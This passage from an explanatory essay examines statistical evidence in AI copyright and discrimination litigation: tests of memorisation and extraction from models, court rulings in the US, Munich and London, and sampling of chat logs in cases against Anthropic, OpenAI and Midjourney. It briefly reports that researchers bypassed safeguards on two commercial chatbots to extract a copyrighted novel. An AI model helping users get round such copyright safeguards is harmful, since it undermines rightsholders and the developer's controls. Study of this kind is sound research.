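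The prompt can produce false positives too. A chatbot told to repeat a paragraph will do so even if the paragraph wasn't in its training data. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues also tried a published method that searches for a short prompt that makes the model output a given sentence. It worked equally well on a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky and on a remark a basketball player made in 2026, years after the model's training ended. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) makes a similar objection to a study that had models expand plot summaries into prose. Each prompt summarised the passage the researchers were looking for, so a model could assemble short matches from the summary.

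The remedy is the ranking test from the discussion of training data. The expert claims memorisation only if the disputed passage scores higher than nearly all comparable text that the model never saw. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues suggest using Wikipedia entries from after the training cutoff as the comparison text, but this is open to the same objection about comparing old texts with new ones.

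That objection is much weaker for long passages. When Cooper, Lemley and colleagues tested Meta's Llama 3.1 on a novel published after its training, no 50-token suffix had a probability above one in a quadrillion, apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations. Their threshold for extraction is one in a thousand, a trillion times higher. Changes in vocabulary between 2015 and 2025 are unlikely to account for a difference that large.

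So a passage can be good evidence of memorisation even when its probability is far too low for it ever to appear in an output. For 50-token passages from books, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues calculated thresholds for memorisation as low as 10⁻²⁷ for the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. They would therefore call a passage "extractable" only if its score is higher than the comparison text's and a realistic number of prompts would almost certainly produce it. A failed extraction isn't evidence that the model hasn't memorised the passage, since another prompt might have worked.

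### What researchers have extracted from books

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues applied the probabilistic measure to 200 books and 14 open-weight models, which anyone can download. They moved through each book ten characters at a time, at each step taking 50 tokens as the prefix and the next 50 as the suffix, and calculated what share of the book fell within at least one extractable suffix. Half the books were a random sample from Books3, the pirated collection. The researchers chose the other half, which included popular titles and works by authors who were suing Meta, so the results don't give an average for books in general.

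Most of the books were barely extractable from most models. Even Llama 3.1 70B completed only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3. But it had memorised George Orwell's *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel almost entirely. The table gives the extractable share of each book at three thresholds.

| Model | Book | 1% or higher | 10% or higher | 50% or higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
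| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |

All three models were trained on Books3, so a book's presence in the training data is a poor guide to how much of it a model will memorise. The amount that can be extracted also depends on the length of the prompt. About 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* was extractable from Llama 3.1 70B with 50-token prefixes, and nearly 80% with 800-token prefixes.

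These percentages describe fragments of about 38 words, so the researchers also tested whether a model could reproduce a whole novel. They gave Llama 3.1 70B only the opening characters of the Harry Potter novel, "Mr. and Mrs. D", and later the chapter headings, and had it continue from its own output. It produced a nearly exact copy of the whole book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. They describe this as an extreme case, unlike most of the other books they tested.

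Commercial chatbots have safeguards against reproducing memorised text, and their makers don't publish the token probabilities. Ahmed and colleagues therefore measured how much the outputs of four commercial models overlapped with the text of books in August and September 2025. They extracted 95.8% of the same Harry Potter novel from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. Gemini and Grok produced the text in response to a plain request, while Claude and GPT-4.1 produced it only after the researchers bypassed their safeguards. The researchers extracted nothing from a novel published in July 2025, after all four models' training data ended.

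Most of the attempts on the eleven books still in copyright recovered 10% or less of the text. Each figure comes from a single run, and the settings differed between models, so the results can't be used to rank the companies. A small percentage can still amount to a good deal of copying. For example, the 4.0% from GPT-4.1 was about 3,200 words. The models tested are no longer current, but they are newer than those at issue in the main case against OpenAI.

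### Kadrey v. Meta

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, thirteen authors sued Meta for training Llama on their books. In June 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria, in San Francisco, ruled that the training was fair use. He found that even prompts designed to make Llama reproduce its training data produced no more than about 50 words of any plaintiff's book, and inferred that this was too little to harm the market for the books. He also rejected the plaintiffs' claim that Llama itself was a derivative work, meaning an unauthorised adaptation of their books.

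Cooper, Lemley and colleagues later found that less than 0.4% of Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim* was extractable from any model they tested, which is consistent with the judge's finding. But they also found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised most of *We Were Eight Years in Power*, by another plaintiff, Ta-Nehisi Coates. This and the judge's finding can both be true, because each fragment in their study is shorter than 50 words. A test that asks for 50 tokens at a time will never return a longer passage, however much of the book the model has memorised. A court told that a model produced "no more than 50 words" therefore needs to know whether the test could have returned more.

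The ruling depended on the evidence in that case. Ahmed and colleagues note that the plaintiffs in *Kadrey* and in *Bartz*, a case authors brought against Anthropic, did not show that the models could output substantial parts of their books.

### Munich and London

GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for songwriters, had much stronger evidence when it sued OpenAI in Munich over the lyrics of nine German songs. OpenAI did not dispute that the lyrics were in its training data, and ChatGPT reproduced them in response to simple requests. On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court compared the outputs with the originals and held that the lyrics were too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence. It concluded that the model had memorised them and that both the outputs and the memorised text inside the model were infringing copies.

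The court used no p-value or comparison set. Its reasoning is still statistically sound for a full verse of distinctive lyrics, for the same reason that a long verbatim passage is strong evidence of training, but it would be much weaker for a chorus that repeats a common phrase. OpenAI appealed, and the appeal was pending when Ahmed and colleagues published their study in January 2026.

A week before the Munich ruling, the High Court in London reached the opposite conclusion about a different kind of model, the image generator Stable Diffusion. The photo agency Getty Images had sued its maker, Stability AI. By the end of the trial Getty had dropped its copyright claims over training and outputs, but it still argued that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the UK. Justice Joanna Smith rejected this, holding that the model's weights had changed through exposure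 to Getty's pictures but did not store them. In December 2025 she gave Getty permission to appeal on this point.

The two rulings applied different statutes to different evidence. GEMA could show the court lyrics to nine songs that the model had produced, while the London ruling did not rest on any such outputs. The findings of fact are compatible, because a text model could memorise nine songs while an image model memorised very few of its training pictures. The courts disagree on the legal question of whether weights that can produce a work count as a copy of it.

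No US court has decided whether a model itself can contain a copy of a work, according to Lemley and Cooper's *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026). They predict that US courts will find a copy inside a model only if the work is straightforward to extract, though they call that outcome unsatisfying as policy. The US Copyright Office has taken the broader view that anything the weights contain is a fixed copy. Lemley, a Stanford law professor, has represented the defendants in *Kadrey* and *Bartz*, and he and Cooper co-wrote the main studies of extraction from open-weight models. Both sides can use findings from those studies, but more replications by independent teams would help a court.

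If a model is a copy, every download of an open-weight model could be another infringing copy, and US law allows damages of up to $150,000 per infringed work. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues also argue that memorisation claims are poorly suited to class actions, because a model may have memorised all of one author's book and none of another's.

### The prompting experiments in the OpenAI litigation

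The biggest experiments come from the consolidated New York cases in which authors and news publishers are suing OpenAI and Microsoft. The parties asked Judge Sidney Stein for summary judgment in early September 2026, and he had not ruled by late October. Most of the publicly available figures come from two OpenAI briefs, both titled *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), one on the news publishers' claims and the other on the authors' claims.

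| Who ran the experiment | Works | Scale | Result, according to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's expert | 710 random news works | over 68,000 outputs | no regurgitation |
| OpenAI's expert, with adversarial prompts | 19 news works, one per outlet | over 9,400 prompts | 2.3% of the content on average |
| Experts for three groups of news plaintiffs | those plaintiffs' works | over 250 million prompts | partial text from under 2.6% of works, and on average under 4.4% of each of those |
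| The authors' expert | the authors' books | over 5.3 million prompts | longest passage 1,899 words, or 0.62% of *A Game of Thrones* |

OpenAI's zero comes from 68,000 outputs, but these were not independent trials, because the expert produced about 96 outputs for each of 710 works. If a model hasn't memorised an article, all 96 attempts will fail for the same reason. If the trials had been independent, the rule of three would put the true rate below about 0.0044%, or one output in 23,000. In the worst case, where all the outputs about a work have the same result, there are only 710 trials and the limit rises to 3/710, or 0.42%. The news plaintiffs assert rights in about 10.8 million works, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*. So the study can't rule out that the same kind of prompt would produce copied text from as many as 46,000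 of them.

The right limit probably lies between those two. Statisticians estimate the effective number of trials by dividing the total by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of outputs per work and ρ is the correlation between them. With m = 96 and a correlation of 0.1, the 68,000 outputs are equivalent to about 6,500 independent trials, and the limit is 0.046%. But the expert can't estimate ρ from an experiment with no positive results, and would have to take it from another study. All these limits apply only to the sort of prompt the expert used.

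The 2.3% figure has a different weakness, because an average over 19 works doesn't show how the copying was distributed. The model could have reproduced a sentence or so of every article, or 44% of one article and nothing from the other 18. Copyright protects works individually, so the second pattern would matter a great deal to the owner of that article. Taking one work from each outlet also gives a small outlet the same weight as The New York Times, which asserts rights in about six million articles.

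OpenAI presents the plaintiffs' 250 million prompts as an extreme effort that yielded little. But if the experts spread them evenly over all the works, they made only a few dozen attempts per article. A small percentage of the archive is also still many articles, since 2.6% of the Times's six million would be about 157,000. OpenAI also compares the amounts extracted with the 16% of each book that the plaintiffs' experts extracted in the Google Books case, where an appeals court found fair use. That comparison is relevant to whether the use was fair, but not to whether the model contains a copy.

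The plaintiffs' account is harder to describe because much of it is redacted. PPC Land reports that the news plaintiffs, in a 92-page brief, ask for judgment on copying at five stages, including the models' outputs. For now they press the output claim only against Microsoft, because they have also filed a motion asking the court to punish OpenAI over its handling of stored conversations. In that motion, The New York Times (2026) and the other publishers allege "substantial and systematic" regurgitation of their work.

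The Authors Guild's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026) asserts in a heading that the models reproduce the authors' books to users, but the passage beneath it is blacked out. The brief also quotes an OpenAI presentation which said that the training objective made its "models want to regurgitate" their training text. OpenAI says that memorisation happens in the unusual case where a passage appears many times in the training data. Both descriptions are partly right. Training rewards a model for predicting the exact next word, and the books that researchers have found to be heavily memorised are mostly famous ones that other texts often quote.

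The Times's best-known evidence is an exhibit to its complaint showing ChatGPT reproducing the newspaper's articles. In March 2026 OpenAI asked the court for the prompts and outputs behind the exhibit and for permission to question the consultant who worked on it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT's Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026). Without the full set of attempts, nobody can tell whether a striking output was typical or one success in thousands.

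### What a model contains and what users see

OpenAI mainly objects that the plaintiffs' experiments don't resemble ordinary use. It says the authors' expert relied almost entirely on prompts that gave the models passages from the authors' books and instructed them to continue word for word. Experts for the news plaintiffs used models and settings not available in ChatGPT. Matthew Sag, a law professor at Emory University who supports neither party, takes a similar position on fair use. In a heading of *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026), he argues that courts should judge how far a use transforms the original by "outputs under realistic conditions".

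The objection that adversarial prompts are unrealistic is a good one if the question is whether ChatGPT competes with the books. Hardly anyone would pay for a chatbot to extract a novel in fragments, least of all someone who already has the text to use as prompts. But the objection is poor if the question is whether the model contains a copy. An expert who supplies one page of *A Game of Thrones* and gets back the next 1,899 words has learned something about the model, because those words were not in the prompt. A prompt used for this purpose doesn't have to be realistic, though the test does need a comparison with text the model hasn't seen.

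OpenAI's description of its safeguards also shows why ordinary outputs are a poor guide to what a model contains. The company says it trains its models to refuse requests for copyrighted text and runs a filter that checks outputs against a stored index. It built the index by running internal tests for passages the models were more likely to regurgitate. A filter can keep a memorised passage from reaching users, but it doesn't remove the passage from the weights. What the weights contain matters more for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one gets the weights without the company's filter.

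Lemley and Cooper expect US courts to adopt a test under which the two questions would partly merge, because courts would consider how hard extraction is when deciding whether there is a copy at all. Difficulty is a matter of degree, and the number of prompts measures it imperfectly. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues report that someone who controls how the model selects its words can sometimes extract a passage with a probability of only 0.1% in a single attempt, but users of a commercial chatbot have much less control.

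The effort needed to extract a passage may also affect who is responsible for the copy. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues think the case against a developer is stronger when a simple prompt produces the text, as in Munich, and weaker when a plaintiff's lawyer has to run thousands of prompts to get one infringing output. But even a rare output can occur many times on a service with many users. Prompting experiments can measure how often a given opening produces the rest of a passage, but not how many users type such openings, so the parties in New York have also fought over records of real conversations.

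## What can a sample of user conversations prove?

A random sample of stored conversations can show roughly how often a chatbot did something for its users. It is a poor way to find one particular conversation, and it can't establish that an output infringed anyone's copyright. The result's reliability depends partly on sample size, but often more on who chose the conversations and what the company had already deleted. Sampling has worked very differently across copyright cases against Anthropic, OpenAI and the image generator Midjourney.

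### Why the parties sample

Output logs, the stored records of users' prompts and the model's replies, are too numerous for anyone to read and can be hard to search. OpenAI (2025) told the New York court that it compresses conversations for long-term storage and can then search only a little metadata, such as the date. To find every conversation that mentions The New York Times, it would have to decompress billions of them.

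In *Concord v. Anthropic*, music publishers are suing over song lyrics. The relevant logs contain hundreds of millions of records of conversations with Claude from September 2023 to March 2024. The publishers wanted evidence of how people typically use Claude, beyond the 500 songs named in the suit. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Resolving Discovery Disputes* (2025), Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen cited the difficulty and burden of searching the whole dataset and told Anthropic to produce a "statistically significant" sample instead.

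Statistical significance is a property of a test result, not of a sample. Olivia Chen, a data scientist at Anthropic, made this point in *Declaration of Olivia Chen in Support of Anthropic's Sampling Proposal* (2025). Chen took the judge's reference to a statistically significant sample to mean a representative one, large enough to estimate how often users ask for lyrics.

### How many records are enough?

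Suppose a fraction p of all records are lyric requests, and an expert estimates p from n randomly chosen records. The standard error of the estimate is √(p(1 − p)/n), and the 95% margin of error is z = 1.96 times that. For a rare event it makes sense to state the margin as a share of the rate itself. With a relative margin r of 25%, an estimated rate of 0.01% has a range from 0.0075% to 0.0125%. Setting the margin equal to r·p and solving for n gives

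n = z²(1 − p) / (p·r²)

| Assumed rate | Relative margin | Records needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 25% | 614,595 |
| 0.01% | 20% | 960,304 |
| 0.01% | 5% | 15.4 million |
| 0.006% | 25% | 1,024,365 |
| 0.006% | 11.3% | 5 million |
| 0.006% | 5% | 25.6 million |

When p is tiny, 1 − p is almost 1, so the formula reduces to n·p ≈ (z/r)², where n·p is the expected number of hits. A 25% margin therefore requires about 61 hits and a 5% margin about 1,537, however rare the event is. Making the margin five times narrower always requires 25 times as many records.

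This explains most of the gap between the two sides' proposals. Anthropic offered 1 million records and the publishers asked for 24.5 million. As Concord Music Group and Anthropic's *Joint Discovery Submission Regarding Dispute as to Sampling Protocol* (2025) shows, both sides did the calculation with 95% confidence and a rate of 0.006%, which the publishers accepted only for the sake of argument. They differed on the margin, with Anthropic choosing 25% and the publishers 5%. (The formula gives 25.6 million for the publishers' choice. A correction for the finite size of the dataset may account for the difference.)

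Chen called a 25% margin of error widely accepted for extremely rare events. The judge struck the paragraph defending it because of a faulty citation, according to *Magistrate Judge van Keulen strikes part of Anthropic's Olivia Chen's declaration* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2025), and Concord Music (2025) replied that the article Anthropic had meant to cite gives margins from 10% to 50%. Which margin is right depends on what the estimate is for. The difference between 0.0045% and 0.0075% hardly matters for deciding whether lyric requests are a large part of Claude's use, but it matters a lot if someone will multiply the rate by hundreds of millions of records to estimate damages.

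The assumed rate was also a guess. Chen said that without a pilot sample, a rate as low as 0.01% would be reasonable to assume for a rare event. Anthropic pointed out that the publishers had alleged that "countless" users asked for lyrics, and were now treating such requests as extremely rare. The publishers answered that they wanted to study many kinds of prompt, some much rarer than others. A pilot sample would have settled this better than argument. Another solution is to keep drawing random records until the sample contains a fixed number of hits, which guarantees roughly the desired precision whatever the rate is.

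In May 2025 Judge van Keulen ordered Anthropic to produce a sample of 5 million prompt-output pairs. Midpage's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025) gives the sample's margin of error as about 11.3%. At the assumed rate of lyric requests, the sample would contain about 300 of them.

### What the Concord sample can't find

The publishers also said that one of Anthropic's founders had used Claude to look up their lyrics, and argued that a sample of 1 million records was too small to capture such rare events. But a sample of 24.5 million would probably have missed the founder's search too. The exact size of the dataset is under seal. If it held 500 million records, a sample that size would have about a 5% chance of including any given one.

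Finding a particular event takes a targeted search. Judge van Keulen's March order provided for this separately by requiring Anthropic to disclose its employees' usernames in the records it produced. For the 317 songs with distinctive titles, she also had the company search for each title within 20 words of "lyrics". These searches can find good examples, but a random sample is needed to tell how typical they are.

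The parties also disputed how to select the records. According to Chen, the publishers wanted all records from fixed days before and after they filed suit. She objected that this would ignore differences between weekdays and weekends and the rapid growth in Claude's user base, and might include prompts from the publishers' own investigators. Those prompts could make up a substantial share of the lyric requests. If the dataset held 500 million records, a rate of 0.006% would mean 30,000 lyric requests. The publishers have produced nearly 5,000 prompt-output pairs that they relied on in their pleadings. If all of these were lyric requests from the same six months, one lyric request in six would have come from the publishers' side. The March order also dealt with this problem by requiring Anthropic to identify the publishers' prompts where it knew of them.

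Judge van Keulen also barred Anthropic from later arguing that the sample doesn't represent the six-month dataset, so the company can't produce a sample and then dispute it if the results are bad. But this doesn't make the sample representative, and the publishers would still need some way to find out if Anthropic had drawn it badly.

### From 1.4 billion ChatGPT logs to 20 million

By OpenAI's account, the news publishers suing it proposed a sample of more than 1.4 billion conversations in May 2025. OpenAI offered 20 million in June. The publishers then asked the court to order 120 million, covering December 2022 to November 2024, but later agreed to start with 20 million. In August they sent OpenAI a list of the conversations they wanted, picked from metadata.

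The two sides next fought over whether the publishers would see all 20 million conversations. OpenAI wanted to search the sample and hand over only the relevant ones. It cited the publishers' estimate that these made up 0.001% to 0.006% of the sample, or 200 to 1,200 conversations. OpenAI said the rest contained private matters such as users' finances and immigration status.

In an *Order* of 7 November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang required OpenAI to produce the whole sample with identifying details removed. She noted that OpenAI had relied on the sampling formula in *Concord* but had not explained why that court's later order to hand over all 5 million records should not also apply to it. She later added that conversations without any copied text were relevant to OpenAI's defences. The publishers also need those conversations to calculate how often copied text appears in the sample, and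 they can't check whether OpenAI's search missed anything if they see only what it found.

Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026, finding that Judge Wang had adequately balanced users' privacy against the relevance of the logs, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. By then OpenAI had produced the sample with 19 billion redactions, and Judge Wang called the redacted sample "unusable" at a hearing that month. OpenAI produced a less redacted version a week before the end of fact discovery, the period for collecting evidence.

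### Twenty-four in 20 million

OpenAI's expert searched the sample for the publishers' articles and found 24 instances of verbatim regurgitation, a rate of 0.00012%, according to OpenAI's *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026). OpenAI repeated the figure in a 23 October brief, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). No judge has ruled on the figure.

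If the instances were independent, their number would follow a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean. With 24 instances, the estimated standard deviation is 4.9, so a rough 95% interval is 24 ± 9.6, or 14 to 34. An exact calculation, which allows for the distribution's lopsided shape at small counts, gives 15.4 to 35.7. So the data are consistent with a long-run average of about 15 to 36 instances per 20 million conversations, or a rate between 0.00008% and 0.00018%.

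The same rate, one in 830,000, would mean about 12,000 instances in 10 billion conversations, with an interval from 7,700 to 17,900. The publishers say that OpenAI has compressed tens of billions of ChatGPT logs, so the real total could be several times higher. The rate and the count describe the same finding, but each side has an obvious reason to prefer one of them.

A larger sample would have narrowed the interval but still shown that exact copying was rare per conversation. At the same rate of copying, 20 million conversations give a relative margin of about 40%. The 120 million that the publishers requested would have contained about 144 instances, for a margin of 16%, and 1.4 billion would have reduced the margin to about 5%.

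According to OpenAI, the publishers' experts also reported very low rates. The expert for The New York Times and the Daily News group found 0.00011%, which would be 22 instances in 20 million. The other publishers' figures range from 0.000002% to 0.00002%. The lowest figure would be less than one conversation in 20 million, so the expert who reported it must have used a larger denominator, perhaps by including more logs or counting individual replies. The rates can't be compared directly without knowing what each expert counted.

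The result also depends on what counts as an instance. The longest verbatim passages that OpenAI mentions are 29 and 43 words. Exact matching can miss lightly altered copies, and the publishers say the remaining redactions, including some of their names and web domains, made the logs harder to search. They are also suing over answers that used retrieval-augmented generation, in which ChatGPT fetched their articles from the web while replying. A count of verbatim copies doesn't measure how often ChatGPT paraphrased an article it had fetched.

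OpenAI's safeguards also affect the rate, because the logs record only what reached users. In March 2026 Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs from before it introduced a filter against regurgitation, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Comparing the two sets could suggest how much copying the filter stopped, though the models and users changed over the same period.

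### Deleted conversations

A confidence interval does not account for conversations that users have deleted, and people who copied articles may have been especially likely to delete theirs. Judge Wang raised this possibility at a hearing in January 2025, giving the example of someone who uses ChatGPT to get around a paywall and then deletes the conversation. On 13 May she ordered OpenAI to keep output logs that it would otherwise delete. Three days later she refused to reconsider, in *In re Open AI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig. 5.16.25 Order* (2025).

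OpenAI then suggested a way to test her theory in a *Proposed Order* on conversation data sampling (2025). It would draw 5 million rows from all the logs for one month, including deleted and temporary chats it had kept under her order. It would draw another 5 million from only the chats that users had not deleted or marked as temporary. It would then search both samples for the publishers' names and web domains and the word "paywall", and compare the number of hits. If the publishers did not claim to find a material difference, her preservation order would end.

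The design is reasonable, but it could easily miss a real difference because ordinary chats make up much of both samples. Suppose 10% of chats are deleted or temporary, and these are twice as likely as ordinary chats to contain a search term. The overall rate is then 10% higher than the rate for ordinary chats. If the term appears in 0.006% of ordinary chats, the expected counts are 330 and 300. The standard error of the difference is √(330 + 300), or about 25, so a gap of 30 could easily be chance. Comparing deleted chats directly with ordinary ones would have been a much better test. OpenAI ran a sampling exercise on its recent logs, but the results are blacked out in the public filings.

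### The sanctions motion

In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for its handling of the logs. The News Plaintiffs (2026) allege that OpenAI deleted billions of conversations after The New York Times sued in December 2023, and kept deleting them after the May 2025 order. They say that about 5% of the conversations they had chosen for the sample disappeared before OpenAI retrieved them, and that OpenAI replaced them with others. OpenAI replaced another 731,402, citing a "processing error". The publishers put the total replaced at 10% of the sample, or more than two million conversations, but the two figures they disclose add up to roughly 1.7 million.

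The substitutions alone probably don't overturn the finding that verbatim copying was rare. Suppose OpenAI replaced 10% of the sample and all 24 instances came from the 18 million original conversations that remained. The original sample would have contained twice as many instances only if the rate in the two million missing conversations was nine times as high as in the rest. That is possible if people were hiding what they did, but random deletions would have changed the count by only two or three. The publishers' more specific complaint is that the substitutions left too few conversations that used web retrieval, which could badly bias an estimate of how often ChatGPT drew on their articles. Their expert's figures on this point are redacted.

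The billions of conversations deleted before the publishers chose their sample are a bigger problem, because the sample cannot show how those conversations differed from the ones that were kept.

The publishers also say the sample may have been unnecessary. OpenAI repeatedly told the court that it had no practical way to search its logs for their work. But according to the motion, by June 2023 the company had assembled 78 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, and an OpenAI engineer admitted under oath in April 2026 that the company could search output logs.

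They want the court to:

- bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million logs for any purpose, while letting the publishers use them as examples of how ChatGPT works;
- find that the logs show, or would have shown, "substantial and systematic" regurgitation and use of their articles, and tell the jury that this finding is binding;
- stop OpenAI from arguing otherwise, and make it pay their costs.

When a court finds that the loss of electronic records has harmed the other side, Rule 37 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets it order only what is needed to cure the harm. It may presume that the lost records were unfavourable only if it finds that the party that lost them intended to deprive the other side of them. Barring OpenAI from using the sample seems proportionate if the publishers prove that it broke the preservation order. The finding they want on regurgitation goes much further,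 because it would replace a measured rate, which is close to the one their own expert found, with a conclusion that no surviving sample supports.

OpenAI opposed the motion in August. It accused the publishers of trying to "rewrite history" and of seeking an "end run around proving their case", and said it had spent millions of dollars producing evidence (MLex, *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'*, 2026). It also argued that the publishers had based their request on routine practices and mischaracterised events (Mealey's, *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion*, 2026). The court appears not to have ruled on the motion by early December 2026. The requests for summary judgment were still pending on 2 November (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026).

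### Midjourney's 385 jobs

Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in June 2025, and Warner Bros. later filed a case of its own. They say that users generate pictures of their characters, such as Darth Vader and Scooby-Doo. Midjourney stores each prompt together with the resulting images or video as a "job". Two agreed orders, one for public jobs and one for those that users made privately, set out how it must sample them. Minerva26's *Disney v. Midjourney* (2026), an article by the lawyer Kelly Twigger, describes the procedure:

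1. The parties agree on keywords for each character or group of characters. Every job whose prompt matches them goes into that character's "bucket".
2. Midjourney runs each job's identifier through SHA-256, a standard function that turns any input into a long, random-looking number called a hash.
3. It sorts the jobs by hash and produces the 385 with the lowest values, along with more than twenty fields of data about each.
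4. Responsible staff sign a certification that they followed the method and excluded nothing except under the agreed criteria.
5. Midjourney also hands over a Verification List of every identifier in the bucket with its hash.

Anyone who runs SHA-256 on the same identifier gets the same hash, and nobody can predict it without doing the calculation. Sorting by hash therefore shuffles the jobs into an order that Midjourney can't control, as long as it assigned the identifiers before the parties chose the method. The studios can repeat the calculation and confirm that they received the right 385 jobs.

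The list also shows how many jobs are in each bucket and lets the studios check for omissions. If their investigators made 300 Darth Vader images with prompts that match the keywords, all 300 should be on the list. If they are, the rule of three puts the share of missing jobs below about 1%, at least for jobs like those. But the list can't show jobs that the keywords missed. A user who asks for "a tall villain in a black helmet with a red laser sword" may get Darth Vader without the job entering the bucket.

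The number 385 comes from the formula for an absolute margin e, measured in percentage points:

n = z²·p(1 − p) / e²

The product p(1 − p) is largest when p is 50%, so using that value gives a large enough sample for any rate. With e at 5 points, n is 3.8416 × 0.25 / 0.0025, or about 384.2, which rounds up to 385. If 270 of the 385 jobs show the character, the studios can say that about 70% of the jobs in the bucket do, give or take 5 points.

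A margin of 5 percentage points is useless when the rate is 1%. Suppose the bucket for the superhero the Flash contained every prompt with the word "flash", including those about cameras and lightning. If 0.5% of the jobs showed the character, there would be about a 15% chance that none of the 385 sampled jobs did. In a bucket of 50 million jobs, the sample could therefore miss 250,000 pictures of him. If four of the 385 showed him, the estimate would be about 1%, with an interval from about 0.3% to 2.7%. Estimating a 1% rate to within 0.25 percentage points takes a sample of about 6,100 jobs.

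A similar problem arises when an expert asks a question about only part of the sample. Twigger describes a sample of 383 documents in which only eight are of the relevant kind, and quotes a range of 35% to 97%. That range fits a percentage measured within the eight, such as six out of eight. It can't be the range for how common those documents are, which would be about 0.9% to 4.1%. If eight of Midjourney's sampled jobs showed the Flash and its moderation system had flagged six of them, the studios would know very little about how often the system recognises him.

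### What each sample lets the other side check

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Midjourney |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 5 million prompt-output pairs | 20 million conversations | 385 jobs per character |
| Who chose the records | Anthropic, under the court's order | The publishers, from metadata, with later substitutions by OpenAI | The hash function |
| Main safeguard | Anthropic can't call the sample unrepresentative | The publishers know which conversations they asked for | A signed certification and a full list of eligible jobs |
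| Lowest rate it can estimate to within 25% | about 0.0012% | about 0.0003% | about 14% |

Twigger argues that a small verified sample can be worth more than a large unverified one. OpenAI and the publishers agree that the publishers selected the 20 million conversations, so Twigger is not quite right that nothing in the OpenAI process showed the publishers how they were chosen. The publishers could also tell from their own list that conversations had gone missing. But they can't check whether the metadata covered everything or whether the substitutes resemble the conversations they replaced.

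A sample can be verifiably honest and still be too small. Midjourney's, however honestly the company drew it, would be far too small to reliably detect something that happens once in 830,000 conversations. But a large sample can also be verifiable. OpenAI could have selected the 20 million conversations with the lowest hashes, published the hashes of all eligible conversations, and put the chosen ones in a separate archive the same day. The publishers could then have checked the selection without reading any private chats, and routine deletion would not have affected the sample.

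### Rates, counts and infringement

A sample of user conversations directly estimates how often something happens in them. That rate helps answer questions about typical use, which matter to fair use, and shows whether an example is typical or rare. Publishers and Anthropic's *Joint Discovery Statement Regarding the Court's October 12, 2025 Order* (2025) quotes the argument that if the music publishers show Claude's safeguards failing in their own tests, Anthropic must in fairness be able to show how often the safeguards did not fail.

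Turning a rate into a count requires knowing the size of the population, and the count's margin of error grows with that size. Twigger's example is a rate of 70%, give or take 5 points. In a bucket of 50,000 jobs, that is 35,000 jobs, give or take 2,500, and with 50 million jobs it is 35 million, give or take 2.5 million. The Verification List is valuable partly because it gives the studios a population figure they could otherwise only guess.

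Neither number is a finding of infringement. Under the Midjourney orders, experts may extrapolate from the sample to estimate how many prompts produced a given character, and neither side may call the sample unrepresentative, but both may still dispute whether any particular output infringes. A picture may be a parody, and a 29-word match with a news article may be a quotation from a public speech, so someone has to look at the outputs and apply the law to them.

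US courts award statutory damages for each work infringed, not for each copy, so the number of articles matters as well as the number of passages. The estimated 12,000 regurgitated passages in 10 billion conversations could come from 12,000 articles or from a few dozen that many users requested. The 24 passages in the sample come from at most 24 articles, but multiplying the number of articles by 500 could overstate the total, because the same articles may recur in other conversations. If the 24 passages came from 24 different articles, the sample probably missed many more, but if they came from three, it may have missed few. OpenAI's public brief doesn't give the number of articles.

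## When does a statistical disparity show that an algorithm discriminates?

A discrimination claim compares how often something happens to different groups. In the US, a gap between two groups doesn't prove unlawful discrimination on its own. If the gap is too large to be chance and the plaintiff can trace it to a particular practice, the defendant has to justify the practice. Courts disagree about how large the gap must be. No US court appears to have heard both sides' statistics and then ruled on whether an AI hiring tool has an unlawful disparate impact.

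### Who has to prove what

Disparate impact is discrimination shown by a practice's unequal effects on groups, without proof of intent. The Supreme Court recognised it in 1971 in *Griggs v. Duke Power*, a case about a company that required a high-school diploma and test scores for jobs that didn't need them. In 1991 Congress wrote the idea into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law on job discrimination. A case has three steps:

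1. The plaintiff must prove that a particular employment practice causes a disparity by race, sex or another characteristic that the law protects.
2. The employer must then prove that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. For a scoring tool, it might offer a study showing that people with higher scores do the job better.
3. If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by proving that a less discriminatory alternative would serve the employer's needs and that the employer refused to adopt it.

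The third step can be easier to test for software than for a traditional exam. An expert with access to the model can remove an input or move the cutoff, then measure how much the gap shrinks and how much accuracy drops.

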